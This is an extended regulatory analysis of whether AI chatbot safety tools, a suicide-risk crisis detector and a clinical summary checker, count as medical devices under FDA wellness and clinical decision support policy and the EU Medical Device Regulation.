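The January 2026 policy then included the example of a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. The FDA now treats such a product as a low-risk wellness product if its maker has validated the blood pressure values and makes no claim that implies medical use. On 17 June 2026 the agency closed the case with its *Closeout Letter* (2026), citing the new policy and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. It wrote that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified".

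WHOOP won permission to keep selling, but the FDA did not concede that the feature had never been a device. The letter applies only to that product, and the agency did not withdraw its argument about measurements inherently tied to a diagnosis, so a vendor could easily take too much comfort from the outcome. WHOOP also spent 11 months in open dispute with the agency, which a small company might not survive.

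The argument about inherent association could be applied to a suicide-risk score, since it is hard to think of another use for one. The vendor's one good reply would be that the FDA could compare WHOOP's feature with a long line of cleared blood pressure monitors, and there is no similar line of suicide-risk software. But the agency's point about false reassurance applies at least as strongly to a detector, because a chatbot operator that trusts it may leave a suicidal user without help. The new policy doesn't help the vendor either, because it covers estimates of bodily measurements.

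A wearable maker also needs validated blood pressure values to qualify under the policy, but it no longer qualifies if it claims clinical accuracy. It therefore has to be careful about how it describes the results of its validation study.

### The advisory committee's definition

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel mostly of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The agency's definition for the meeting, given in the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), covers digital products for diagnosing, curing, easing, treating or preventing psychiatric illness, "including those with uses that increase a patient's access" to mental health professionals.

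The last part could worry the vendor of a detector that refers users to a crisis line. If "including" adds a new category, any tool that connects people with professionals might be a device because of the referral alone. The more natural reading is that a product must first have one of the listed medical purposes, and that improving access is one way to serve it, so a crisis-line referral would not by itself make the detector a device. The vendor might also argue that many people who answer crisis lines are trained volunteers, not mental health professionals, but that is a weak argument to base a business on.

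The definition has limited legal weight because the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) carries a notice that it is for discussion only and is not guidance. It also defines mental illness using DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, which treats suicidal thinking as a symptom of depression. That gives the vendor some room to argue that suicide risk is not a psychiatric condition.

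A remark by Jay Gupta, an assistant director in the FDA's device centre, is a bigger problem for the detector than the definition is. He told the committee that mental health diagnostics can include not only tests that give a definite diagnosis but also products that assess or monitor patients, or that provide predictive information, "such as predicting future substance abuse relapse, or future self-injurious behavior". He also listed a missed or delayed identification of a crisis, including suicide, among the risks of such products. Wording 3, "Identifies users at risk of suicide", is very close to his example of predicting self-injurious behavior. He was giving examples in a talk, not announcing a rule, but his remark makes it harder for a vendor to say that the FDA has never considered suicide prediction a device function.

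The vendor can draw a better argument from the same meeting. The FDA's executive summary described "suicidal ideation monitoring and reporting" as a risk control, and committee members suggested a single-tap button that would connect a patient to emergency help. Detecting a crisis can evidently be a safety precaution within another product as well as a diagnosis. But the product under discussion, a therapy chatbot, was itself a device. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, also said at the start that the meeting was not about widely available generative AI, which is where most of the detector's customers would be.

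Speakers at an FDA advisory committee meeting disagreed about whether wellness tools can be kept separate from medical ones. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, thought the existing framework handled the main risks of low-risk wellness tools. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

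Zuckerman seems right about the users, whatever one thinks of the legal categories. Her point is also why a wellness chatbot needs a crisis detector, since some people in crisis will use it even if the operator doesn't sell it for them. At Gray Sky AI, a counsellor steps in when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. The company's chief executive, who also spoke, supports the rule that AI tools should not claim to diagnose or treat.

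### What the detector's seller would have to drop

The FDA ends its policy with questions that a seller can work through in order. Wording 3 fails before the question about risk, because it is neither a claim about general health nor a claim about how a healthy lifestyle affects a chronic disease. Wording 4, which includes a sensitivity figure and an alert to a clinician, fails for the same reason and also has several of the disqualifying features.

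Wording 1, "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies", and wording 2, "Flags conversations that mention self-harm for human review", also fall outside the wellness policy, since blocking replies and sorting conversations are not wellness activities. But a product outside the policy is not automatically a device. That depends on the definition in section 201(h), under which wording 1 is fairly safe and wording 2 is uncertain.

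The vendor could still seek the policy's protection by repackaging the detector for stress-coaching chatbots as a tool that "notices when users seem stressed and suggests a break". The vendor would then have to give up the statements in the table, though all of them might be true of the classifier.

| True statement | Problem under the policy | What the vendor might say instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Identifies users at risk of suicide" | States a screening purpose | "Notices when a conversation becomes stressful" |
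| "Catches 90% of the users whom clinicians rate as at risk" | Claims clinical accuracy | Nothing about performance |
| "Uses the cut-off from a clinical suicide-risk scale" | Refers to a diagnostic threshold | Nothing about the cut-off |
| "Alerts a clinician to contact the user at once" | Prompts a specific clinical action | "Suggests that the user talk to a professional" |
| "Psychologists rated our training conversations for suicide risk" | Refers to a clinical condition and hints at clinical equivalence | "Mental health experts advised us" |

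A buyer choosing between two detectors would lose the information it most needs, which is how many suicidal users each one misses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that experts warn some chatbot guardrails may be ineffective. The advisory committee said device makers' studies should take account of false negatives. The vendor would lose out too, because companies outside the FDA's reach forgo the recognition that comes with a reasonably rigorous review, as National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) observes.

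Dropping the statements might not work. A product's function can also disqualify it, and the repackaged detector would still compute a suicide-risk score against a clinical cut-off. If the FDA found internal documents describing the score, the vendor would be in WHOOP's position, but with a less popular product. To fit the policy honestly, the vendor would have to build a different tool that responds to ordinary stress and has no suicide-risk score, but that tool would be no use in a crisis.

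## Qualifying as decision support for clinicians

The wellness policy bars claims of clinical accuracy, so a vendor that wants to tell buyers how well its tool works needs another way to stay outside the device rules. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act may provide one, because it excludes some clinical decision support (CDS) software from the device definition. The FDA calls software that qualifies "non-device CDS". The summary checker fits the exclusion fairly well, but the crisis detector fits it badly, mostly because a suicide alert is urgent.

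To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. Input: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system".
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendation: it supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
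4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations, so that the seller does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

All four concern what the seller intends, so the vendor's web pages, sales talks and design choices count as evidence here too.

Congress also barred software that fits the legal description of a Class III device, the highest-risk class, from using the exclusion. The health secretary can remove a particular function from the exclusion by formal order, after inviting comments, if the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Class III limit could matter to the crisis detector because an FDA advisory committee considered that class for generative mental-health devices in 2025.

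The statute has not changed since 2016, but the FDA's interpretation of it has. The current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that corrected a 6 January version, which had replaced the final guidance of September 2022. Guidance does not bind the FDA or the public, so a vendor may take another approach if it satisfies the statute.

### What the software may read

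The FDA treats a signal as something, such as the heart's electrical activity, that a system measures in, on or outside the body for a medical purpose, and a pattern as a series of such measurements. Decision support software may analyse a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, which is medical information, but not the readings of a continuous glucose monitor, which are a pattern. No fixed number of results makes a pattern. The FDA now says that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form one, but it counts hourly pulse readings, and even five consecutive intervals between heartbeats, as patterns.

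A typed conversation does not measure the body, so a detector that reads only text should meet the input criterion. A detector for voice chatbots is less certain to qualify. At an online town hall in March 2026, someone asked the FDA about software, backed by a published validation study, that analyses a short voice recording to make recommendations about mental health. Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director, answered that it would probably fail both the input and the medical-information criteria, according to the transcript, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The argument is better for a detector that transcribes speech and judges only the words, but the question did not cover that design.

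The FDA considers medical information about a patient to be the type of information that clinicians use in the patient's care, such as symptoms, certain test results and discharge summaries. In 2022 the agency required it to be something clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Since January 2026, less familiar information can also count if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance.

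A person who tells a therapist that they want to die has given medical information, but the same words typed to a shop's chatbot might not count because the writer is not anyone's patient. A classifier may also rely on wording patterns that no guideline or journal has established as linked to suicide. In a comparable FDA example, a tool does not qualify because it predicts cardiovascular risk partly from genetic variants of no established relevance. A detector that points to explicit statements about suicide therefore has a better case for qualifying than one that infers risk from a change in someone's punctuation.

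### Who gets the recommendation, and in what form

The recommendation has to go to a health care professional, which the FDA defines as someone with a licence, registration or certification to provide health care. The definition includes nurses, psychologists and clinical social workers, but not content moderators or the chatbot's users. Software that gives patients or caregivers recommendations about a disease remains a device, although the FDA may choose under other policies not to enforce the rules against it.

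The vendor of wording 2, "Flags conversations that mention self-harm for human review", could meet part of the recommendation criterion by changing "human" to "licensed clinician". But the change would also be evidence of a medical purpose, so a tool that is arguably not a device would probably become one unless it met every criterion.

Qualifying also depends on the form of the recommendation. The FDA accepts a list of options for the professional to consider, ranked or unranked, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Its 2022 guidance applied this strictly. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes a sentence from that guidance that disqualified software for reporting that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease or for giving a risk score for one. Almost any diagnostic classifier does one or the other.

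The FDA deleted that sentence in January 2026 and announced a new policy of enforcement discretion. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Before the change, according to the law firm Covington, developers had seemingly needed to offer a list of options even when good practice allowed only one. At the town hall, Deoras confirmed that the policy also covers software that outputs a single risk score, where a single score is clinically appropriate.

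Lawyers disagree about how to describe this change. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, software that gives a single recommendation can now be non-device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger conclude that such software still fails the recommendation criterion and that the FDA is only choosing not to regulate it. Their reading fits the text of the guidance better. The difference matters because the FDA can reverse that choice, as it can with the wellness policy.

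The FDA also does not explain how to tell when only one option is appropriate. Ankeet Tanna, a clinical consultant, suggests in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that the agency still expects a list but accepts that some lists have only one item. This is a sensible reading of the guidance's antibiotic example, in which software recommends one drug from a patient's symptoms and history, but it is harder to apply to a suicide-risk score. Official advice in England is against using models to predict repeat self-harm, so a vendor could struggle to show that a score is appropriate, let alone the only appropriate output.

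Software that adds up a patient's answers to an established questionnaire seems to carry less regulatory risk than a classifier that computes its own score. In an October 2022 webinar, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a participant asked about online calculators, including one for the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. Sonja Fulmer of the FDA replied that the agency does not focus on simple calculations that clinicians use in normal practice, though she did not mention the GAD-7 itself.

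A vendor that relies on the FDA's website could apply an outdated interpretation. In May 2026, *Step 6* of the FDA's online tool for guiding developers through its digital health policies still gave the 2022 interpretation, including the rule against risk scores.

### Urgent decisions

Under the recommendation criterion, the 2022 guidance also excluded software that supports time-critical decisions. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcription of that version despite its title, preserves the wording. The FDA removed this exclusion in 2026. Urgent tools still can't qualify, though according to Tanna many people concluded from the change that they could. A tool must meet every criterion, and the agency still holds that urgent software fails the one on independent review, because a professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its recommendations. FDA staff gave the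 same explanation in the 2022 webinar.

The choice of criterion matters because the new enforcement discretion covers software that fails the recommendation criterion but meets the others. Urgent software fails the independent review criterion, so it isn't covered.

The FDA's reasoning depends on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. A clinician may follow bad advice, which the agency calls an error of commission, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them, an error of omission. The FDA argues that urgency makes the bias worse because the clinician has too little time to consider anything else.

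Several examples in the guidance pair a tool that the FDA will tolerate with a close variant that it will not. Faruq and Deoras's (2026) town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the criteria each variant fails.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still oversees | Criterion that the variant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Independent review |
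| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Independent review |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Independent review |
| Drafts a summary, with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image | Input |

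Deoras said at the town hall that, despite the 24-hour example, a prediction about the next day is not necessarily a device. It depends on how quickly the professional has to decide. Mark Sendak of Duke had asked in 2022 for a cut-off in hours or days, and had asked whether a developer could escape the rule by training its algorithm to predict further ahead. Brendan O'Leary of the FDA replied that there was no single cut-off, because the answer depends on the condition and on where in the health system the patient is.

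O'Leary also told developers to provide recommendations and avoid alarms. A reminder that a patient seems to have missed a flu shot would be acceptable. In its guidance, the FDA classes software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional, even if it uses only ordinary medical information. However, Deoras said that an alert can qualify as decision support if it presents a recommendation that meets all four criteria, including enough time for review.

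### Putting the evidence in front of the clinician

Urgency aside, a vendor meets the independent-review criterion mainly by giving professionals enough information. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover:

- the purpose of the software, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs as input, and how to obtain it;
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
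- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The study results should allow a professional to judge the software's likely performance and limits for their own patients. For example, the algorithm might be untested in a group of people, or its accuracy might vary a lot for them.

One of the FDA's examples shows that disclosure can decide whether software is a device. The software ranks authorised treatments for depression by using the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies. Its use is not urgent, its labelling names the intended users and patients, and the clinician can see which facts it takes from the record. The FDA still counts it as a device because the vendor does not supply the full study reports, and the software does not show which studies best match the patient or pass on the warnings from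 the treatments' labelling. A very similar tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs and provides all of this information is not a device.

A performance figure alone is not enough to qualify software as decision support either. In another example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. It is a device because the clinician cannot tell which information it used, whether the training and validation cases were independent, how the cases varied by breast density and ethnicity, or which variables influenced a particular recommendation.

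A vendor that chooses the decision support route therefore has to state its evidence, while under the wellness policy it would have to leave out accuracy figures. In this respect, the decision support rules are much better for buyers of AI safety tools.

The list is a set of recommendations, though, and a vendor may find another way to make independent review possible. The 2026 version also asks for less detail than the 2022 one, whose disclosure requirements Gonzalez and Newberger thought were "virtually impossible to meet". Developers can now summarise their general approach at a level that suits the user. The FDA doesn't examine any of this before sale, because software that qualifies is not a device. A vendor could therefore publish the results of a weak study, and clinicians would have to notice the weakness themselves.

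The criterion does not rule out complex AI. O'Leary said in 2022 that even deep neural networks could qualify, and Deoras said in 2026 that software with a large language model may qualify if the professional can review the basis for its recommendations. That condition is hard to meet when a classifier produces only a score. The vendor can display the messages that raised the score, but it may not know exactly how the model weighed them.

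### The summary checker

The summary checker's vendor may not need the decision support exclusion. Congress separately excluded administrative support, and Covington notes that the FDA has previously signalled that this covers some functions that facilitate clinical documentation. The exclusion for electronic patient records does not cover software that interprets or analyses the data for diagnosis or treatment, according to a law journal article, *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018). The checker analyses the record, and clinicians use the summary to treat patients, so a cautious vendor should also test the checker against the four decision support criteria.

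The checker can safely compare a summary with typed notes, laboratory results and radiologists' reports. But if the summary says "oxygen levels stayed stable overnight" and the checker tests this against hourly readings, the FDA would probably say that the checker is analysing a pattern and so fails the input criterion. The vendor could have the checker skip such statements and tell the clinician that it skipped them. The rest of the material is plainly medical information, since the FDA mentions discharge summaries by name.

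The checker probably meets the recommendation criterion too, because it marks sentences rather than giving a diagnosis or treatment plan. The FDA says that drug allergy warnings meet this criterion, and marking a missed penicillin allergy works much like such a warning. The FDA also tolerates software that drafts a radiology summary for a professional to revise and finalise, and it would be strange to regulate a tool that checks drafts more strictly than one that writes them.

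Clinicians can easily review the lines that the checker marks independently, because the checker can show the conflicting passage from the record beside each one. Unmarked lines are harder to review, because a clinician who sees no mark may stop reading carefully and miss a mistake that the checker also missed. This is the error of omission that concerns the FDA. The vendor can reduce the risk by linking every statement to its source in the record. It should also publish how many unsupported statements the checker missed in testing and which kinds of record it did worst on.

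The vendor's claims could still disqualify the checker. "Highlights statements to verify before you sign" leaves the judgment to the clinician, but "No need to reread the summary" invites them to rely on the checker, and documentation would not make up for that. A claim about emergency handovers would also be a problem, because the clinician may have only a minute or two. If the vendor avoids these claims and the hourly readings, the checker is probably not a device in the United States.

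### The crisis detector under wording 4

Wording 4, which includes a 90% sensitivity figure and an alert to a clinician, is the only one of the four that mentions a professional, so only it has a realistic chance of qualifying for the exclusion.

The detector reads text, so it should meet the input criterion. The vendor has a decent argument that it meets the medical information criterion if the customer is a telehealth clinic whose users are patients, and a weaker one if the customer runs a general chatbot. The detector fails the recommendation criterion because it reports one specific finding about one person. The vendor would therefore need the FDA's enforcement discretion, which requires that a single score be clinically appropriate and that the detector meet every other criterion. Arguing that suicide risk is not a "condition" wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector would then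 fail the recommendation criterion for that reason too, though it might not need the exclusion at all.

Wording 4 almost certainly fails independent review, so the exclusion probably does not cover it. The closest example in the guidance is the sepsis or stroke alarm, which also warns a professional that someone may die without prompt action. The vendor's best reply is that a clinician can read the worrying messages in a couple of minutes and form their own view, while the signs of sepsis may be scattered through a long record. That difference is real, but the FDA's example makes no exception for evidence that is quick to read, and the vendor would be risking its product by relying on one.

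The 90% figure helps the vendor here, but the clinician would also need to know who took part in the test, how the researchers decided which of them were truly at risk, how many people the detector wrongly flagged, and whether it works less well for some groups, such as teenagers or people writing in a second language. A vendor whose evidence was like MindGuard's, with few risky messages and no real patients, would have to disclose those limits.

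The vendor could redesign the product to remove the urgency. For example, a psychologist might get a weekly list of patients whose messages over the past month suggest growing risk, with the relevant passages and several options for follow-up. This version would not help a patient in immediate danger, but it has a fair chance of meeting all four criteria. It might still fail because the FDA also treats software that predicts heart failure hospitalisation from daily readings as time-critical, without saying how far ahead the software predicts.

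### When the output goes to another program

The FDA's guidance assumes that a person reads the software's output. A guardrail usually sends its output to another program, often as a label or a number. The guidance does not cover this arrangement, so a vendor has to work out who the user is from what the second program does.

In the simplest case, the chatbot reacts, for instance by softening its reply or showing a crisis line. No professional receives a recommendation or reviews anything, so the guardrail cannot meet the last two criteria. Failing them does not make it a device, and a guardrail sold under wording 1, "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies", doesn't need the exclusion as long as nothing else shows a medical purpose. But a vendor that claims to identify suicidal users can't use the exclusion if the result goes only to the chatbot.

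In other products the second program passes the result to a clinician, perhaps through the inbox of a hospital's record system. The clinician is then best read as the user, because what matters under the statute is whom the recommendation is for. The vendor has to make sure the clinician receives the basis for the result along with it. If the guardrail sends only "0.93", the clinician can't review the basis for that score, even if the vendor's website explains the model thoroughly. The vendor would also need to send the relevant messages and known limits, and get the customer to display them.

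If a hospital connects the summary checker to the model that writes the summaries, the model could rewrite each unsupported line before any clinician sees it. Patients might get better summaries, but the clinician would not learn that the draft had contradicted the record, and the vendor would lose most of its argument for the decision support exclusion. The vendor would have to rely on the administrative support exclusion or keep a visible list of the changes for the clinician to check.

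### Objections from lawyers and clinicians

Many lawyers complain that the FDA has added conditions that Congress did not write. Cooley (2023) made this point about the 2022 guidance, and Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana objected on similar grounds in April 2024. One such condition is urgency, which section 520(o)(1)(E) does not mention. Critics can add that Congress already gave the health secretary a formal procedure for dangerous software, with a comment period, whereas the FDA issued its 2026 guidance without asking for comments.

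The FDA has a reasonable argument for considering urgency, since Congress required that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and someone who has to act at once often can't. The argument is convincing for a sepsis alarm but less so for the many tools of intermediate urgency, because the agency will not say how much time is enough. Medmarc found that the 2026 version has provoked less backlash, probably because it relaxed the rule on single recommendations.

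Cooley also criticises the FDA's evidence on automation bias, noting that the agency cites only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers. The paper's age does not show that the bias has gone away, and a doctor who decides quickly from their own observations differs from one who acts on a score they cannot check. But the FDA should be able to cite studies of clinicians by now. The FDA also compares a hurried professional with a careful one, when a person in crisis at night may have no professional to turn to. That seems a good reason for the FDA to review urgent tools quickly, but not to leave them unreviewed.

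Gonzalez and Newberger generally think that the FDA has been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The disclosure that the FDA recommends partly addresses this risk, since a clinician can refuse to use a tool with no good study behind it. But that depends on busy clinicians reading the documentation and having the training to spot a bad study.

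Critics including Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, also feared that the 2022 guidance would lead companies to limit what their products can do to avoid regulation, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The 2026 version removes one reason to do so, because a developer no longer has to add other options to a list when only one makes sense. The crisis detector's vendor still has a reason to limit its product, because replacing an immediate alert with a weekly list improves its chances of avoiding regulation.

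## How European law turns the stated purpose into a risk class

A vendor that has kept its tool outside US device law has to assess it again for Europe, which has no exclusion for clinical decision support. The governing law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR. The vendor first has to determine whether its software is a device and, if so, which of the four classes it belongs to.

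The stated purpose affects both whether software counts as a medical device and which risk class it gets, while possible harm affects only the class. The main guidance on software is the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities chaired by the European Commission. Under this guidance, the risk of harm is not a criterion for device status. A guardrail can therefore stay outside the MDR if nobody sells it for a medical purpose, no matter how many suicidal users it misses.

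### The definition of a device

Article 2(1) covers software that its manufacturer intends for use on human beings for a specific medical purpose. Apart from tests on samples such as blood, the purposes are:

- diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease;
- diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of an injury or disability, or compensation for one;
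- study, replacement or alteration of part of the body, or of a physiological or pathological process.

The list includes prediction but has no equivalent of the "other conditions" in the US statute. The crisis detector's vendor could therefore argue that a suicide attempt is an injury and that the second item does not include predicting or preventing injuries.

The argument would probably fail. Suicidal thinking is a symptom of depression, and the third item could cover it as a pathological process. The MDCG already treats software that scores depression from a patient's mood and anxiety as a diagnostic device. The introduction to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to reform the MDR, describes medical purposes as concerning "a disease, injury or other condition". This loose summary has no legal force, but it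 suggests that the Commission reads the definition broadly.

Article 2(12) defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer gives for it in the label, the instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's review of the clinical evidence. US authorities can infer intent from almost any evidence, but the European list includes only information from the manufacturer, so a hidden risk score or a customer's unexpected use should count for less in Europe. What a salesperson tells a clinic counts as much as what the website says. A disclaimer is also more likely to work in Europe than in the United States, provided that the rest of the vendor's material agrees with it.

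### Two rulings from the Court of Justice

In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), the EU's highest court held that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The Dutch company BioSemi sold a system that records the brain's electrical activity. A German competitor, Brain Products, tried to stop the sales because the system had no CE marking as a medical device, and BioSemi answered that it did not intend the system for medical use. The Court gave the example of sports goods that measure how organs work without any medical use.

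The ruling interpreted an older directive, but the MDR's reference to "specific medical purposes" supports the same reading. The ruling is the best authority for a vendor that uses wording 1, "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies". If a machine that records brain activity can stay outside device law because of what its maker intends, a text filter for customer-service chatbots should be able to as well.

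*Snitem* (C-329/16), decided in 2017, is less reassuring for safety vendors. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe. Philips and the French trade association Snitem argued that Philips's program was a device that already had a CE marking and should not need a second approval. The Court agreed that software is a device in respect of a function that uses one patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it does not act on the body. Software that only archives, collects and transmits data is not a device.

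The summary checker closely resembles the Philips program. In the United States, software that warns about a drug allergy can qualify as decision support and avoid being classed as a device. In the EU, the same warning probably makes the software a device, even if the clinician is shown the evidence behind it.

### The five steps in the guidance

The MDCG turned the definition into a series of decision steps in 2019 and revised its guidance in June 2025. The guidance does not bind anyone, since only the Court can give a binding interpretation, but notified bodies and national authorities rely on it. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a plain summary by a regulatory consultancy, puts the main point bluntly: the answers depend almost entirely on what the maker claims, and hardly at all on how the software works. The vendor goes through these steps:

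1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that process input data and create output data? The detector and the checker both are.
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it drive or influence a hardware device? Neither tool does when the vendor sells it on its own.
3. Does it do more than store, archive, communicate, compress or simply search data? Both tools do.
4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? A tool that only told a chatbot company what share of its conversations mentioned self-harm would drop out here, because it would describe a population.
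5. Does it have a medical purpose under the definition? Most of the disputes over safety tools will arise at this step.

MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), a May draft of the revision, closes a possible gap in the third step: searching text with natural language processing does not count as simple search if it contributes to a medical purpose. The vendor of wording 2, "Flags conversations that mention self-harm for human review", therefore can't rely on calling the detector a search tool. The vendor has to show that the review is not medical, which is plausible for content moderators but much less so for a clinic's nurses.

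For the checker, the fifth step is a close call. The guidance treats word processing and data parsing as non-medical tasks, and a vendor could argue that comparing two documents belongs with them. But under the draft, software that analyses or interprets medical information is a device if a medical purpose governs the work. "Highlights statements to verify before you sign" is arguably a claim about documents, while "Prevents medication errors" is about patients and would bring the checker within *Snitem*.

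A vendor can also split its product into medical and non-medical modules. *Snitem* established that only the medical modules of a program need a CE marking, and the MDCG's draft makes the manufacturer responsible for defining the boundaries and explaining them to customers. The detector's vendor might sell an ordinary reply filter to everyone and a certified clinical alert to hospitals. But the manufacturer must also assess any non-medical functions that the medical module needs in order to work. If both modules use the same classifier, retraining the filter against a new trick could alter the certified product. Keeping a separate, frozen copy for hospitals would avoid that, but the copy would gradually become outdated.

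### What Article 7 forbids

Once a tool is a device, Article 7 limits how anyone may describe it. The article prohibits text, names, trademarks and pictures that may mislead a user or patient about the device's purpose, safety or performance by:

- attributing functions or properties to it that it does not have;
- creating a false impression about diagnosis, treatment or what the device can do;
- failing to mention a likely risk of using it as intended;
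- suggesting uses beyond the purpose that the conformity assessment covered.

Even a true statement can violate the last prohibition. If a notified body has certified the detector for adult patients and a salesperson tells a school that it also works well for teenagers, the vendor would be in breach even with good data on teenagers. The prohibition on concealing risks requires the vendor to disclose them. If the detector misses one suicidal user in ten, that is a likely risk, and the vendor has to tell the clinic.

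The MDCG takes Article 7 to mean that clinical evidence must support every claim about a device's medical purpose. Without that evidence, the maker may not CE-mark the software as a device or make the claim. The "90% sensitivity" in wording 4 is therefore acceptable in Europe if the vendor can prove it. Article 7 applies only to devices, so a vendor that sells under wording 1 is subject to general consumer and advertising law instead.

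### Rule 11, clause by clause

Annex VIII of the MDR contains the classification rules, and Rule 11 is the one for software. It has these parts:

- Software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in Class IIa.
- It moves up to Class III if such a decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.
- It moves up to Class IIb if the decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention.
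- Software for monitoring physiological processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in Class I.

The last part covers very little. According to the MDCG, practically all medical software provides information for medical decisions, so the first part applies even to software that predicts a disease. The MDCG's few Class I examples include an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating.

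The class of a fertility app also depends on its stated purpose. An app that calculates a woman's fertile days to help her conceive is in Class I, but Rule 15 puts it in Class IIb if the maker sells it for contraception. Both versions could use the same temperature readings and algorithm. An error may delay a pregnancy when she is trying to conceive, but may cause an unwanted one when she relies on the app for contraception.

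Under the MDCG's interpretation of Rule 11, a detector that is a device at all is unlikely to be in Class I. Critics have long complained that the rule is too strict, and the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, warns that it could further weaken Europe's capacity to innovate. The institute also maintains that some software can still be in Class I, and starts its analysis from the observation that diagnosing and choosing treatment are usually a physician's job. A vendor that sells wording 3, "Identifies users at risk of suicide", to an ordinary chatbot company might use this to argue for Class I, because no physician makes any decision. But the institute itself advises manufacturers to learn the MDCG's interpretation so that they can follow the reasoning of authorities and notified bodies.

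### Following a wrong answer to its worst result

To apply the exceptions in Rule 11, the MDCG assumes that the software gives incorrect information and considers what harm a decision based on it is reasonably likely to cause. The vendor therefore has to trace the harm from both kinds of mistake.

If the detector wrongly flags someone, a clinician may phone a person who is in no danger or, in a bad case, the police may turn up at their door. If it misses someone, the clinician receives no alert and the patient may die. The second outcome is worse, so it determines the class. Read literally, Rule 11 puts the detector in Class III.

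The MDCG's guidance softens this with a table based on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators. The table classifies software by how much it contributes to a decision as well as by how ill the patient is.

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
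| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

In the MDCG's examples, software that diagnoses an acute stroke from images is in Class III. An app that detects an abnormal heartbeat and informs a physician is in Class IIb, because its information drives the care of someone in a critical situation. Software that scores depression is also in Class IIb, because the MDCG considers depression serious rather than critical, but the score amounts to a diagnosis. A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is only in Class IIa, even though cancer can be fatal.

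Wording 4 most resembles the heartbeat app, since the detector notices a warning sign and alerts a clinician. Class IIb is therefore the best estimate. The forum's framework also counts triage and the detection of early signs as driving care rather than diagnosing. But Class III remains possible. Under Annex VIII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), a device allows direct diagnosis if it provides "decisive information" for the diagnosis. A notified body could consider an alert decisive if the clinician would never otherwise have looked at the conversation. The MDCG's table is also only illustrative, so a notified body can apply the regulation's literal text instead.

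The difference matters to a small vendor because the maker of a Class III device normally has to run a clinical investigation (a study on people), while the maker of a Class IIb device can more often rely on existing clinical data.

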